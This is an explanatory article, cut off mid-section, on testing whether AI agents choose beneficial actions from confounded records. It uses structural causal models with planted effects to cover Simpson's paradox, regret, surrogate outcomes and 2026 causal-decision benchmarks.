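# Testing whether AI systems choose beneficial actions under confounding, with structural causal models as ground truth

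## Why the action that looks best in the records can do harm

AI systems that recommend or carry out actions often judge those actions from records such as patient files, server logs and past sales. People's reasons for choosing the recorded actions often affected the outcomes independently of the actions themselves. Statisticians call this confounding. It can make a harmful action look helpful, or a helpful one look harmful, and a system that doesn't correct for it will then choose the wrong action.

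To test whether a system avoids this mistake, an evaluator needs cases with a known right answer, which real records rarely provide. Evaluators often solve this by writing a structural causal model (SCM), a set of equations that describes a small artificial world, and generating the records from it. The equations determine what every action does, so the evaluator knows the right answer, while the system sees only the records. Researchers have long tested statistical methods this way. Tests of AI agents that must act on what they find are much newer, and most of those described here date from 2026.

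### A drug that looks good and does harm

Three variables are enough to show the problem. Suppose that doctors have been prescribing a drug, and let T be 1 for a patient who got it and 0 for one who did not. Y is the patient's health score a month later, higher being better. U is 1 if the patient was robust to begin with and 0 if frail. The doctors could see U at the bedside, but nobody wrote it in the file. The (invented) equations are:

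- U is 0 or 1 with equal chance.
- T is 1 with probability 0.8 when U = 1, and with probability 0.2 when U = 0.
- Y = 5 − T + 4U.

The last line holds the truth about the drug, which takes one point off the health score of everyone who swallows it. Being robust adds four points. The middle line describes the doctors, who mostly gave the drug to robust patients, perhaps for fear that frail ones would not tolerate it. A thousand patients would on average divide up like this:

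| Patient | Drug | Number of patients | Health score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust (U = 1) | yes | 400 | 8 |
| Robust (U = 1) | no | 100 | 9 |
| Frail (U = 0) | yes | 100 | 4 |
| Frail (U = 0) | no | 400 | 5 |

The files don't include the first column. They show only 500 treated patients with an average score of (400 × 8 + 100 × 4) / 500 = 7.2, and 500 untreated patients with an average of (100 × 9 + 400 × 5) / 500 = 5.8. The drug seems to raise the score by 1.4 points, but it actually lowers it by 1 point. A case like this, where the association in the records and the true effect have opposite signs, is called a sign flip.

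The missing 2.4 points are easy to find. Of the treated patients 80% were robust, against 20% of the untreated, and robustness is worth four points: 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. An analyst who reads the gap as an effect credits the drug with the good health of the people who got it. (With a weaker confounder, say one point for robustness instead of four, the gap would be −0.4 and would at least have the right sign.)

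The error does harm once somebody acts on it. A hospital that gave the drug to everybody would expect scores around 7.2 but get 6.0, because half of its patients are frail. Both giving the drug to nobody, which would have produced 7.0, and keeping the doctors' old habits, which produced 6.5, are better.

Confounding can also make a good drug look dangerous. If the drug adds a point but doctors give it mostly to frail patients, the same arithmetic gives a gap of −1.4. Something similar happened with diuretics for diabetic patients with high blood pressure. Patients on diuretics died more often of cardiovascular disease because doctors tended to prescribe the drugs to those whose disease was already severe. Randomised trials later found that diuretics lower that risk.

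Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, illustrate it with a treatment that looks helpful when all patients are pooled but harmful when young and old patients are considered separately. Similarly, the drug in the table above does one point worse in both groups and looks better only when the groups are pooled.

### More records, same error

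Collecting more files does not help. *Some statistical memes which sound correct but aren't quite* (Samsa, 2020) describes the answer from a bigger sample of this sort as "more precise but no less wrong". With 100 files, the 95% confidence interval around the gap (the range of values that would be plausible if sampling error were the only error) runs from about 0.8 to 2.0. With 10,000 it runs from 1.34 to 1.46, and with a million from 1.394 to 1.406. The true value, −1, is outside all three intervals.

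Yoo and Ioannidis (2026), in *Addressing threats to validity in large dataset research*, simulated how unmeasured confounding affects significance tests as datasets grow. Their data had ten candidate causes, two of which had no effect on the outcome and were correlated with it only through an unmeasured confounder. At 1,000 rows, the evidence for those two looked weaker than the evidence for the strongest real causes. At a million rows, they were nearly as significant as the strongest real causes. Yoo and Ioannidis call the general condition "precision without validity", and it is worrying for AI systems, which are often promoted for the amount of data they can take in.

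The example reflects a theorem from *Bandits with Partially Observable Confounded Data* (Tennenholtz, Shalit and colleagues, 2020). The theorem concerns a learner choosing among actions whose rewards depend linearly on features of each case. The learner has old records, but some of the features are missing from them. In the paper's motivating case, chemotherapy, privacy rules remove patients' social and economic circumstances from the records, though these may have influenced both the physician's choice and the outcome. Even with unlimited data, a regression on the visible features converges to their true weights plus an error. The size of that error depends on how the hidden features correlated with the visible ones under the earlier decision-maker, and nobody can compute that correlation from records that omit the hidden features.

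### What it means to intervene

Describing the error precisely requires notation that distinguishes what happens if we give the drug from what happened to those who got it. Probability theory has notation only for the second. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) defines the first using the model's equations.

In an SCM, each equation produces one variable from its direct causes and random noise. Ordinary algebra doesn't preserve this direction, because anyone can rearrange an equation that gives a symptom in terms of a disease so that the symptom seems to determine the disease. In the 1920s, the geneticist Sewall Wright dealt with this by adding to the equations a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and today's causal graphs descend from those diagrams. The graph of the drug model has three arrows, from U to T, from U to Y and from T to Y.

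An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the rest alone. To give everyone the drug, written do(T = 1), strike out the line about the doctors' habits and put "T = 1" in its place. U is still a fair coin, since handing out a drug does not change who was robust beforehand, and the average score is 5 − 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 6. Under do(T = 0) it is 7. The difference is the average treatment effect:

$$E[Y \mid do(T=1)] - E[Y \mid do(T=0)] = 6 - 7 = -1$$

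The gap in the files is a different quantity, $E[Y \mid T=1] - E[Y \mid T=0]$, which is +1.4. The two differ because U influences both which action the doctors took and the outcome. A variable that influences both is called a confounder, or a hidden confounder if it is missing from the data.

Had the doctors written U down, an analyst could have repaired the damage by adjustment, meaning a comparison within each level of U followed by an average over the levels:

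$$E[Y \mid do(T=t)] = \sum_u E[Y \mid T=t, U=u] \, P(U=u)$$

For the drug this is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. Confounding changes only the weights. The naive average uses the same 8 and 4 but weights them by the shares of robust and frail patients among the treated, 0.8 and 0.2, which gives 7.2.

Randomisation also removes the confounding, and nobody has to measure U. If a coin flip decides who takes the drug, it replaces the doctors' equation, and robust patients are, on average, equally common in both groups. Samsa gives this as the main reason for trusting trials: chance balances both the variables that investigators measured and those they did not. In the drug model, 100 randomised patients yield an interval from about −1.8 to −0.2. That interval is wide, but it has the right sign, which a million ordinary patient files could not provide. Samsa cites hormone replacement therapy and drugs for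 irregular heartbeat as treatments on which trials and observational studies reached different conclusions. Researchers call the two kinds of evidence randomised data and observational data, where observational data are records of actions that some earlier process selected by its own criteria.

### The same files from a different world

Even a very capable system could not identify the confounder from the data alone. Consider a second world in which doctors assign the drug by coin toss and the drug itself makes people robust. U is now the patient's condition a week after treatment, and it is 1 with probability 0.8 after the drug and 0.2 without it. The score is still Y = 5 − T + 4U. This world produces exactly the same table, including the 400 robust treated patients with a score of 8. But giving the drug to everyone instead of to no one now raises the average score from 5.8 to 7.2. The true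 effect is therefore +1.4, while an analyst who adjusts for U wrongly gets −1.

No number of files can show which of the two worlds we are in, even if the files record U. We also need to know whether U came before or after the treatment, which is a causal fact. Pearl makes the general point that statistical methods alone can neither detect nor correct confounding bias, and that every causal conclusion from observational data rests on some causal assumption those data cannot test. A larger sample reduces the influence of a bad statistical prior, but it does not reduce the error from a bad causal assumption.

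An effect is identifiable under a set of assumptions if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same data also give the same effect. If we assume the graph in which U comes first and the files record U, the drug's effect is identifiable and equals −1. If the files omit U and we allow for a hidden common cause, the effect is not identifiable, because −1 and +1.4 both fit the data. Pearl shows that an effect can sometimes still be computed using a measured step between action and outcome, even when no recorded variable suffices for adjustment. Confounded records can also be useful when they don't identify the effect. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that a learner who can also try actions while observing every feature learns faster by using such records.

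If an action's effect is not identifiable from the data shown to the AI system being tested, the system cannot work it out from that data, however capable it is. The sensible response is then to ask for an experiment or to hold back from acting.

### Why real records come without an answer key

The drug's effect on a patient is the difference between the patient's score with it and the score without it. For one robust patient who got the drug, the equation gives 8 with it and 9 without it. A real hospital would have no record of the 9, because that outcome never happened. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference: nobody can observe the same unit both with and without the treatment. In Holland's example, a fourth-grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme, so nobody can observe the test score the child would have had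 under the old one.

Holland describes two ways of handling the problem. A scientist can assume that a unit stays the same over time, as someone does when flicking a light switch on and off to see what it controls. Or the scientist can estimate the average effect over a population rather than the effect on each unit, using some units for the treated average and others for the untreated one. Both approaches rely on assumptions that usually can't be tested. A randomised trial takes the second approach, so it gives an average effect with an error bar but doesn't show the effect of each separate decision.

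Trials are also scarce. Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) give the reasons in *Position*: trials are slow and expensive, researchers may not randomly assign a treatment believed to be harmful, participants drop out for reasons related to the treatment, and the controlled setting may not resemble the one where people will use the results. Only a few studies supply both observational and experimental data on the same question. They also note that no real dataset exists for questions about what would have happened to a particular individual.

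An evaluator grading an AI system's choices on real records therefore can't tell whether the system's advice was good, even if it recommended the drug and the patient did well.

### What planting the effect buys

In an artificial world, the evaluator sets the drug's effect. The −1 in the drug equation is a planted effect, which is true by construction and hidden from the system under test. To find out what would have happened to the robust patient without the drug, the evaluator keeps U = 1, sets T = 0 and gets an outcome of 9. The fundamental problem of causal inference does not arise, because the evaluator can compute the same patient's outcome both with and without the drug.

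In the *ACED* benchmark (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), AI agents experiment on a simulated system before recommending a repair. The ground truth also includes "the outcome of interventions the agent never ran", so the evaluator can grade a recommendation that no one foresaw and check whether a better one was available.

A simulation also gives researchers control over the test. *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) describes a generator that produces, for each test case, observational records, the planted effect, lists of the visible and hidden confounders, and a matching dataset in which the action was assigned at random. Rovai can strengthen the hidden confounder to see which decision methods start to fail, or give the randomised data to a system that asked for an experiment. In a hospital, nobody could strengthen a hidden confounder, and getting the randomised data would be a research project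 of its own.

A drawback of synthetic worlds is that they contain only what their designers thought of. Poinsot and colleagues, who defend synthetic experiments, concede that they leave out the "unknown unknowns" and that researchers tend to unintentionally build worlds that suit their own methods. Comparing a system's estimate with the known effect also doesn't show whether the system will choose the right action, since it can estimate an effect badly and still choose correctly, or estimate it well and choose the wrong action.

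### From estimators to agents

Statistical formulas were the first methods tested against planted effects. By the 1940s economists were simulating hypothetical interventions in systems of equations, and anyone proposing a new estimator could check it on data whose true effect they had chosen. Real experiments offered a tougher check where they existed. Poinsot and colleagues count Robert LaLonde's 1986 study among the few that supply both experimental and observational data. Jennifer Hill's 2011 benchmark, which became very popular, combines real and simulated data. It uses real records from the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP), a trial of early support for premature babies, but replaces the real outcome with a simulated one, so the records are realistic and the effect is still known. Such data are called semi-synthetic. In 2021 Alicia Curth and colleagues showed how sensitive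 these benchmarks are to the way outcomes are simulated. When they altered only the simulated outcomes in Hill's data, to make the treatment effect linear, the ranking of the competing methods shifted significantly.

For language models, researchers introduced a different sort of test, the written quiz. In 2023, as Du and colleagues recount, Emre Kıcıman and co-authors found that language models could name the causal relation between two variables from the variables' names alone, and did so better than traditional statistical methods. This task mostly draws on common knowledge. Zhijing Jin and co-authors responded by generating questions from artificial causal graphs, where common knowledge is of little use. On a later quiz of this type, CORR2CAUSE, seventeen language models scored close to chance. Models trained on such questions did well, but no longer did so when the variables were renamed,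 according to the summary in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026).

Du and colleagues made the quiz more like data analysis. They generated 75 datasets from SCMs, asked ten language models about them, and used the coefficients of the SCMs' equations as the correct answers. Each question came in five versions. In the easiest, they named the confounder and told the model to adjust for it, and in the hardest, they asked only whether the treatment affects the outcome. Models did considerably better when they could write and run code than when they had to reason from the raw numbers.

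Even the hardest version, though, specifies which treatment and outcome to consider, and the model's answer has no consequences. The tests of 2026 remove one or both of these simplifications. In Rovai's benchmark, published in May, the cases are routine software operations, such as adding an index to a database or restarting a service, and a decision method must say whether to go ahead. In *CausalaLab* (2026), from the same month, an agent gets old measurements and a limited number of interventions, and must work out a mechanism that carries over to a new object. In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents design drones. In one family of scenarios, an unrecorded level of electromagnetic interference (U) affects both the altitude at which the drones fly (T) and whether they survive (Y), so altitude seems to decide survival. The agent may fly up to 200 drones to investigate, and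 its score is the survival rate of a final fleet of 1,000.

*Openhagen Worlds* (November 2026) includes a small version of this problem in which an agent gets four interventions to find the direct causes of growth. Humidity affects growth only through pressure, but a hidden common cause affects both humidity and growth, so humidity would also appear to be a direct cause in a regression on the records.

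The ACED benchmark (October 2026) can be used to check whether acting is a separate skill from answering, because it tests each in its own part. In one part, agents answer causal questions already framed for them. In the other, an agent must repair a failing production system and explain the fault, using about 25 controls and at most 15 experiments. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 96% of the basic framed questions correctly in one of the set-ups but almost never repaired a system. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 62% of the same questions correctly and had the best repair record, with 43% of its attempts accepted.

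## Deciding what counts as a beneficial action

An evaluator who has planted an effect still has to say which effects are good enough to act on. The usual rule is to act if the effect on the outcome exceeds the cost of acting. With τ for the effect and c for the cost, and 1 meaning "act":

$$a^* = 1 \text{ if } \tau > c, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The drug from the previous section fails this test even if it is free, because its effect is −1. Rovai instead counts an action as safe if its planted effect is above zero, and subtracts a cost of 0.05 separately in the scoring. An action with an effect of 0.03 would count as safe but score −0.02, though this hardly matters when the typical effect is near 3.

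The rule requires the effect and the cost to be in the same units, and the choice of units can change which actions count as beneficial. A promotion may raise purchases most among customers on whom the firm earns little, so a firm that measures the benefit in purchases should send it to different people than one that measures it in profits.

A wrong decision can be cheap or expensive. Decision theorists measure this with regret, the value lost against the best available action:

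$$\text{Regret}(\hat{a}) = E[Y(a^*) - Y(\hat{a})]$$

Here Y(a) is the outcome under action a, after costs, and â is the action that the system chose. Giving the drug to nobody yields an average score of 7.0, so giving it to everybody (6.0) has a regret of 1 per patient, and keeping the doctors' old habits (6.5) has a regret of 0.5. "Best available" also needs a definition. In the repair part of the ACED benchmark, Chen and colleagues find the best repair by searching single controls and combinations of up to three, so a repair with four controls could be better than the reference.

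### Estimating an effect is a different task from acting on it

Suppose an action has a true effect of 2 and costs 1, for a net gain of 1. A system that estimates the effect at 5 acts and has zero regret. A system that estimates it at 0.8 does not act and has a regret of 1, even though its estimate is closer to the truth (off by 1.2 rather than 3).

*Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2021) distinguishes estimating the size of an effect from making a decision, which only requires knowing which side of a threshold the effect is on. Fernández-Loría and Provost compare this with the difference between predicting a probability and sorting things into classes, where statisticians have long known that the best method for one task need not be the best for the other. With unlimited data, the gap between the methods should close, since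 a perfect estimate always gives the right decision. In practice, it can persist even with very large datasets. They cite work on music playlists in which models trained to pick the better option still beat models trained to estimate effects after more than half a billion observations.

Frauen, Melnychuk and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *Treatment effect estimation for optimal decision-making*, for models that are too simple to represent the true effect. For any neural network of fixed architecture, there is some pattern of effects for which the most accurate fit gives worse decisions than another fit the same network could produce. This happens because ordinary fitting favors accuracy on large effects, where the decision is obvious anyway.

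This can happen when an analyst fits a straight line. Suppose a free treatment adds 1 point for young patients, 1 for middle-aged ones and 10 for old ones, and the analyst codes the three equally large age groups as 0, 1 and 2. The best-fitting line predicts effects of −0.5, 4 and 8.5, so the analyst doesn't treat the young patients, and each misses out on 1 point. A flat line at 4 has four times the mean squared error (18 against 4.5), but an analyst using it would correctly treat everyone.

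A test that grades only effect estimates can rank systems in the wrong order. Counting wrong decisions is better. *Observationally Informed Adaptive Causal Experimental Design* (2026) does this by measuring the share of people who would get the worse treatment, and it points out that precision matters mainly where the effect is close to zero. But a count treats a mistake that lowers the outcome by 0.01 the same as one that lowers it by 10, whereas regret weights each mistake by how much worse the chosen action is than the best one.

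Estimates are still useful, though, because a decision is right or wrong only for a particular cost. If the action above cost 3 instead of 1, the estimate of 5 would lead to the wrong decision and the estimate of 0.8 to the right one. A doctor weighing a drug against side effects that differ between patients needs to know the size of the drug's effect, and Fernández-Loría and Provost themselves say that estimates remain important for evaluating decisions. To cover such uses, an evaluator can ask for decisions at several costs.

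### When confounded records are good enough

If the decision depends only on which side of a threshold the effect falls, confounding doesn't change the decision unless it moves the estimate across that threshold. In the drug model, robustness was worth four points, and the estimate has the wrong sign whenever robustness is worth more than about 1.7 points. With a weaker confounder, the effect estimated from the records is the wrong size but still leads to the right decision.

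Confounded records can even be the better choice, because they are usually cheap and plentiful while experiments are small. Take the action with an effect of 2 and a cost of 1 again, and suppose that estimates follow a bell curve around their average:

| Source of the estimate | Average estimate | Standard error | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiment | 2.0 | 1.0 | 16% |
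| Many records, mild downward bias | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.6% |
| Many records, strong downward bias | 0.5 | 0.2 | 99.4% |
| Many records, upward bias | 3.0 | 0.2 | under 0.1% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern comes from Fernández-Loría and Provost, who expect confounded data to support good decisions when the gain in precision from more data outweighs the bias, or when larger effects are more likely to be overestimated. The second situation could happen in advertising, if confounding is strongest for likely buyers and ads also work best on them. The upward bias in the last row would cause an error if it also applied to an action with an effect of 0.5, because that action would appear to have an effect of 1.5 and the system would wrongly carry it out.

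In Rovai's comparison, one method approves actions based on the strength of the association in the records. It decided correctly in all 1,050 cases with moderate confounding. When Rovai made the hidden confounder strong enough to flip the sign of the association, the same method carried out harmful actions in 28% of cases.

If all the test cases are mildly confounded, a decision score can't separate a system that corrects for confounding from one that ignores it. An estimate score would separate them, but it would also penalise errors that don't change the decision. Cases where confounding reverses the sign of the estimated effect avoid this problem, because the uncorrected estimate then leads to the wrong action.

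A system can sometimes decide well without any estimate of the effect. Fernández-Loría and Provost used data from an advertising platform that had shown an ad to a random 85% of about 14 million users. They trained one model to predict the ad's effect on each user, and another, using only users who had not seen the ad, to predict who would buy anyway. The second model was better at finding the people on whom the ad worked, even though it had less than a sixth of the data. People who were likely to buy were also easier to persuade, and buying is much easier to predict than the ad's effect.

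They give three conditions for using predicted outcomes in place of estimated effects: outcomes and effects are correlated, outcomes are easier to estimate, and the task is to rank people. Fernández-Loría and Loría (2025), in *The Amenability Framework*, work out the trade-off between the first two. In one stylised case, true effects vary half as much as the noise in their estimates, while the substitute score varies twice as much as its noise. The score then tracks the true effects better than the effect estimates do if the correlation between the true effects and the score without its noise is above 0.5.

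Ranking is enough for a firm that can afford to reach only 1% of its customers and wants the best 1%. But a ranking isn't enough to decide whether to act at all, since acting may leave even the person at the top of the list worse off. A small experiment can provide the information needed to decide. In simulations in *Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models* (2024), the scores had a correlation of only 0.5 with the true effects, but a method that rescaled them using a little experimental data classified people about as well as a causal model with over 30 times more data.

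Fernández-Loría and Loría also warn that the ranking can backfire if the action harms most people and greatly helps a few. I expect the shortcut to be of little use in Rovai's benchmark, where about half the actions are harmful.

### An average can hide harm

So far each action has had the same effect on everyone. Suppose instead that an action adds 3 points for 60% of people and takes 4 points from the other 40%. The average effect is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 4 = +0.2, so if the action is free, it should be taken under the rule, even though it leaves 40% of people worse off.

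If the records contain a marker that separates the two groups, the best policy is to treat only the 60% who benefit. This gains 1.8 per person, averaged over the whole population, and treating everybody has a regret of 1.6. Without such a marker, treating everybody is the best available policy on average, and the evaluator has to decide whether to count it as beneficial.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, studies the "fraction negatively affected", the share of people whom a change harms. Suppose half of a website's users click under the old design and half click under the new one. The change might have affected nobody, or it might have made every clicker stop and every non-clicker start, which would mean it harmed half of the users. Kallus proves that even a perfect randomised experiment can't determine this fraction, except in degenerate cases such as an outcome that is certain under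 one of the designs. The experiment gives only a range, here from 0 to 50%.

Recorded features can narrow the range. If they split users into one half that clicks 90% of the time under either design and another half that clicks 10% of the time under either design, Kallus's formula gives a harmed share between 0 and 10%.

Researchers who build an SCM can count the people an action harms. Rovai judges each of the 7,470 cases in the semi-synthetic data on premature babies by the treatment's effect in that case. The treatment is harmful in 487 of them, so a rule of treating everyone is right on average but wrong in 6.5% of cases.

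But a fact that the evaluator can count may be one that the system can't discover. If "beneficial" meant "harms at most 5% of people", a system with unlimited experiments might still be unable to tell which actions qualify. It is fairer to define harm over groups that the system can tell apart. Chen and colleagues do so in ACED-QUERY, the part of their benchmark in which agents get ready-framed questions. In its "subgroup-robust" tasks, the action has to improve the target by at least 0.15 in each subgroup. The unit is the average position on an ordered scale of states, so for a yes-or-no outcome 0.15 means 15 percentage points. (One of these tasks has no correct answer, because the intended action improves one subgroup by only 0.145.)

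In a harder variant of ACED's repair part, a treatment helps one hidden subtype and harms the other. The agent has to recommend a policy that depends on a measured marker and also fix a second, unrelated cause.

### A measure can improve while the goal does not

Evaluators and doctors often can't wait for the outcome they care about, so they use a surrogate, an earlier or cheaper measure. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) gives two drugs as examples. The US Food and Drug Administration approved Jardiance for people with type 2 diabetes because it affected blood glucose, and two years later results showed it also reduced cardiovascular deaths. The agency approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it reduced visible plaque in the brain. Later results showed no effect on how patients fared, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug.

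A treatment can also improve the surrogate and make the true outcome worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Two equations are enough to produce it. Let T be the treatment, M the marker and Y the patient's health, and leave out the noise:

- M = 2T
- Y = M − 3T

The treatment raises the marker by 2 points, and each of those points adds one point of health. But the treatment also lowers health by 3 points through another path, so its total effect on health is −1. Even a flawless randomised trial would make the treatment look beneficial if it measured only the marker.

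Besides damage by another route, the surrogate paradox can come from an unmeasured confounder of the marker and the outcome, according to *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016). The paper also cautions that a strong correlation between the two doesn't make the marker a good surrogate. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) notes that randomising the treatment doesn't remove this confounder, because the marker itself isn't randomised. It also describes an individual version of the paradox, in which the treatment worsens nobody's marker and a better marker worsens nobody's health, yet the treatment harms some people. Ma and co-authors, who wrote the 2017 paper, also worked out limits on the share of people this can affect, according to *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026).

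The decision again depends on the sign of the effect. Hsiao and colleagues say they need to know only whether the effect on the true outcome is negative, not how large it is. Their method takes the relation between marker and outcome from an earlier study and calculates how far that relation would have to shift in the new study before the treatment did harm.

In a planted model, the evaluator can show the system the marker but grade it on the outcome. In Chen and colleagues' repair tasks, for example, the agent sees a reported outcome but is graded on a true objective that it never observes. The two usually move together, but in the "surrogate trap" worlds one control changes only the reported outcome. Such a trap is fair only if the agent can detect it by measuring something else, because otherwise even a perfect reasoner would have to guess.

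### Helping one outcome without harming another

Some actions affect two outcomes that people are reluctant to combine into a single score. A screening programme, for example, should catch more disease early without alarming thousands of healthy people. An evaluator could give each false alarm a weight and calculate a single score anyway, or could set a limit on false alarms and look for the action that catches the most disease early within that limit.

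ACED-QUERY's safety-constrained tasks limit how much an action may change a safety outcome while improving the target. Chen and colleagues keep a world only if some action improves the target by at least 0.20 and changes the safety outcome by at most 0.08. When they grade an answer, they lower the limit on the safety change to 0.05. In one of these tasks, the agent has to make the detection of disorders more timely without adding to the burden of false positives. Switching to an expanded metabolic panel passes because it raises early detection from 64.5% to 88.6% and leaves the false-positive burden essentially unchanged.

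The two safety margins don't quite match. Taken literally, they could let an action that changes the safety outcome by 0.06 qualify a world for the benchmark and then fail the grading. A limit also gives odd results near its edge. An action that improves the target by 0.60 and worsens safety by 0.06 fails, while one that improves the target by 0.20 and worsens safety by 0.04 can pass. If the grading instead weighed safety against the target, the first action could easily rank higher. The causal model doesn't settle whether to use a limit or a weighting, because it gives the effects on both outcomes but not their relative importance.

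### The definition belongs to the evaluator

Rovai acknowledges this and calls utility "a *specified scoring rule*", not something intrinsic to the action. The definition also changes between the paper's datasets. In the software cases, an action is safe if its planted effect is positive. In the data on premature babies, the effect on the individual child has to be positive. In records from an online fashion shop, a product is safe to recommend if people click on it more often than average when the shop displays products at random. By that standard, a jacket that gets slightly fewer clicks than average is unsafe to recommend, though showing it to someone does no harm in the ordinary sense.

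The planted outcome is the evaluator's definition of benefit, so the test measures causal competence under that definition, not whether a system wants good outcomes. A system that cares about patients but misreads the records will recommend the harmful drug and fail, while an indifferent system that handles confounding well will pass. The same skill would also help that system find the action that lowers health scores the most, if someone asked for it.

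## Building the causal model and planting the effect

After defining benefit, an evaluator writes equations in which some actions are beneficial, others are harmful, and the records are misleading about which are which. Two equations can be enough. Rovai's benchmark, Causal-ToolBench, generates every case from the same pair.

### Two equations

The cases come from six families of software operations: database indexes, service restarts, migrations, caches, log retention and Git branches. In a case from the first family, an agent proposes adding an index to a database table, and the outcome is the response time saved, in milliseconds. The agent gets records of earlier cases with and without an index. Two visible variables, query volume and write volume, influenced both whether a table got an index and how much time the index saved. There may also be a hidden confounder, such as whether an experienced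 engineer looked after the table.

The first equation gives the probability that a case got the action, and the second gives the outcome:

$$P(T=1) = \mathrm{sigm}\Big(\sum_i \gamma_i U_i\Big)$$

$$Y = \beta_0 + \theta T + \sum_i \beta_i U_i + \varepsilon$$

T is 1 if the case got the action and 0 if not. The U's are the confounders, visible and hidden, each rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The logistic function, sigm(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50%, 2.5 becomes 92% and −2.5 becomes 8%. Each γ determines how strongly a confounder pushes towards the action, and each β how strongly it moves the outcome. θ is the planted effect, and the noise ε follows a bell curve.

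For each record, the generator draws the confounders, samples T with the probability given by the first equation, and computes Y from the second. The system under test receives the records without the hidden confounders. For the paired randomised dataset, the generator assigns T at random and leaves the outcome equation unchanged. This is the same as deleting the line about the doctors' habits in the drug example.

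In the second equation, θ is a single number, so the action has the same effect on every row of a case and can't harm a subgroup while helping on average. The confounders can shift the outcome up or down, but they can't change the action's effect.

### When the sign flips

Suppose that a single confounder matters and that it is hidden. By the second equation, the average outcome is β₀ + θ + β·E[U | T=1] for cases that got the action and β₀ + β·E[U | T=0] for the rest. The difference between the two is what an analyst finds in the records:

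$$E[Y \mid T=1] - E[Y \mid T=0] = \theta + \beta\,\big(E[U \mid T=1] - E[U \mid T=0]\big)$$

The last term is the bias, which equals the confounder's coefficient in the outcome equation times the difference in the confounder's mean between treated and untreated cases. In the drug example, the bias was 4 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 2.4.

Econometricians call this omitted-variable bias. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives a version that allows for visible confounders. If the analyst adjusts for them by regression, the bias depends on the part of the gap that they leave unexplained. Adjusting for a visible variable that closely tracks the hidden one therefore reduces the bias. Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, found something similar in a simulated system. As the observed action became a better proxy for the hidden cause, the causal model's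 advantage in mean squared error over a purely observational model fell by about half, from 0.254 to 0.132.

The direction of the bias depends only on the signs of the two coefficients. Researchers who suspect a confounder but can't measure it often reason this way informally, which *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) calls signing the bias. Rovai uses the same reasoning to set traps. In harmful cases, the hidden confounder makes the action more likely and raises the outcome, so the action looks better than it is. In beneficial cases, the two coefficients have opposite signs, so the action looks worse than it is.

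For the sign to flip, the bias must also be larger than θ. Its size depends on the gap, which depends on γ. Take a confounder that follows a standard bell curve and alone determines who gets the action. Half of the cases then get it, and the gap is

$$E[U \mid T=1] - E[U \mid T=0] = 4\,E[U \cdot \mathrm{sigm}(\gamma U)]$$

This has no simple closed form but is easy to compute numerically. The gap is about γ when γ is small and approaches 1.6 as γ grows, which is the distance between the averages of the upper and lower halves of a bell curve. If both coefficients equal s, the bias is close to s² for small s and grows roughly in proportion to s for large s.

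The table gives results for the eight strengths at which Rovai tested decision methods. The last column is Rovai's measurement for PolicyGate, the rule mentioned earlier that approves actions according to the association in the records. The other columns follow from the formula, assuming no visible confounders.

| Strength s | Gap in U | Bias | Cases with a 10–90% chance of getting the action | PolicyGate's false executions |
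|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.2 | nearly 100% | 0.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 97% | 0.0% |
| 1.5 | 1.06 | 1.6 | 86% | 0.2% |
| 2.0 | 1.21 | 2.4 | 73% | 5.1% |
| 2.5 | 1.31 | 3.3 | 62% | 30.5% |
| 3.0 | 1.38 | 4.1 | 54% | 44.1% |
| 3.5 | 1.43 | 5.0 | 47% | 45.6% |
| 4.0 | 1.46 | 5.8 | 42% | 45.6% |

Rovai specifies the range of θ only in the benchmark's code, but its typical size can be worked out from the oracle's score. The oracle is given θ and always decides correctly, so it scores the absolute value of θ in every case, minus 0.05 when it acts. It averages 2.76 in the strongly confounded cases, which implies an average effect size of about 2.8. Combining this with the score for refusing everything gives an average of roughly 3 for harmful actions and 2.5 for beneficial ones.

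The bias passes 2.8 between strengths 2 and 2.5, and PolicyGate breaks down over the same range. It carries out about one in nine of the harmful actions at strength 2, about two thirds at 2.5, and nearly all at 3. The false-execution rate levels off at 45.6% because that is the share of harmful actions in the sweep, and PolicyGate is by then carrying out all of them. Its average score at that point is −1.80, close to the score of a rule that carries out every harmful action and refuses every beneficial one. The visible confounders, which the calculation ignores, evidently make little difference.

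Estimates go wrong at much weaker confounding than decisions do. When Song and Cai raised the strength of a hidden cause from 0 to 1 in their simulated system, the observational model's mean squared error rose from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model given the true causal structure stayed at about 0.040. PolicyGate made almost no false executions until the bias exceeded half of the typical effect, and then failed within a narrow range of strengths. An evaluator who tests only one strength could easily miss that range and conclude that a method is safe or that it is useless.

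### The moderate and adversarial regimes

Rovai's main comparison uses two regimes. In the moderate regime, any hidden confounder has coefficients of at most 0.6. The bias it adds is at most about 0.33, against a typical effect of 2.9, so the association nearly always has the right sign. Visible confounders can add bias too, but evidently not enough to matter, since PolicyGate gets every moderate case right.

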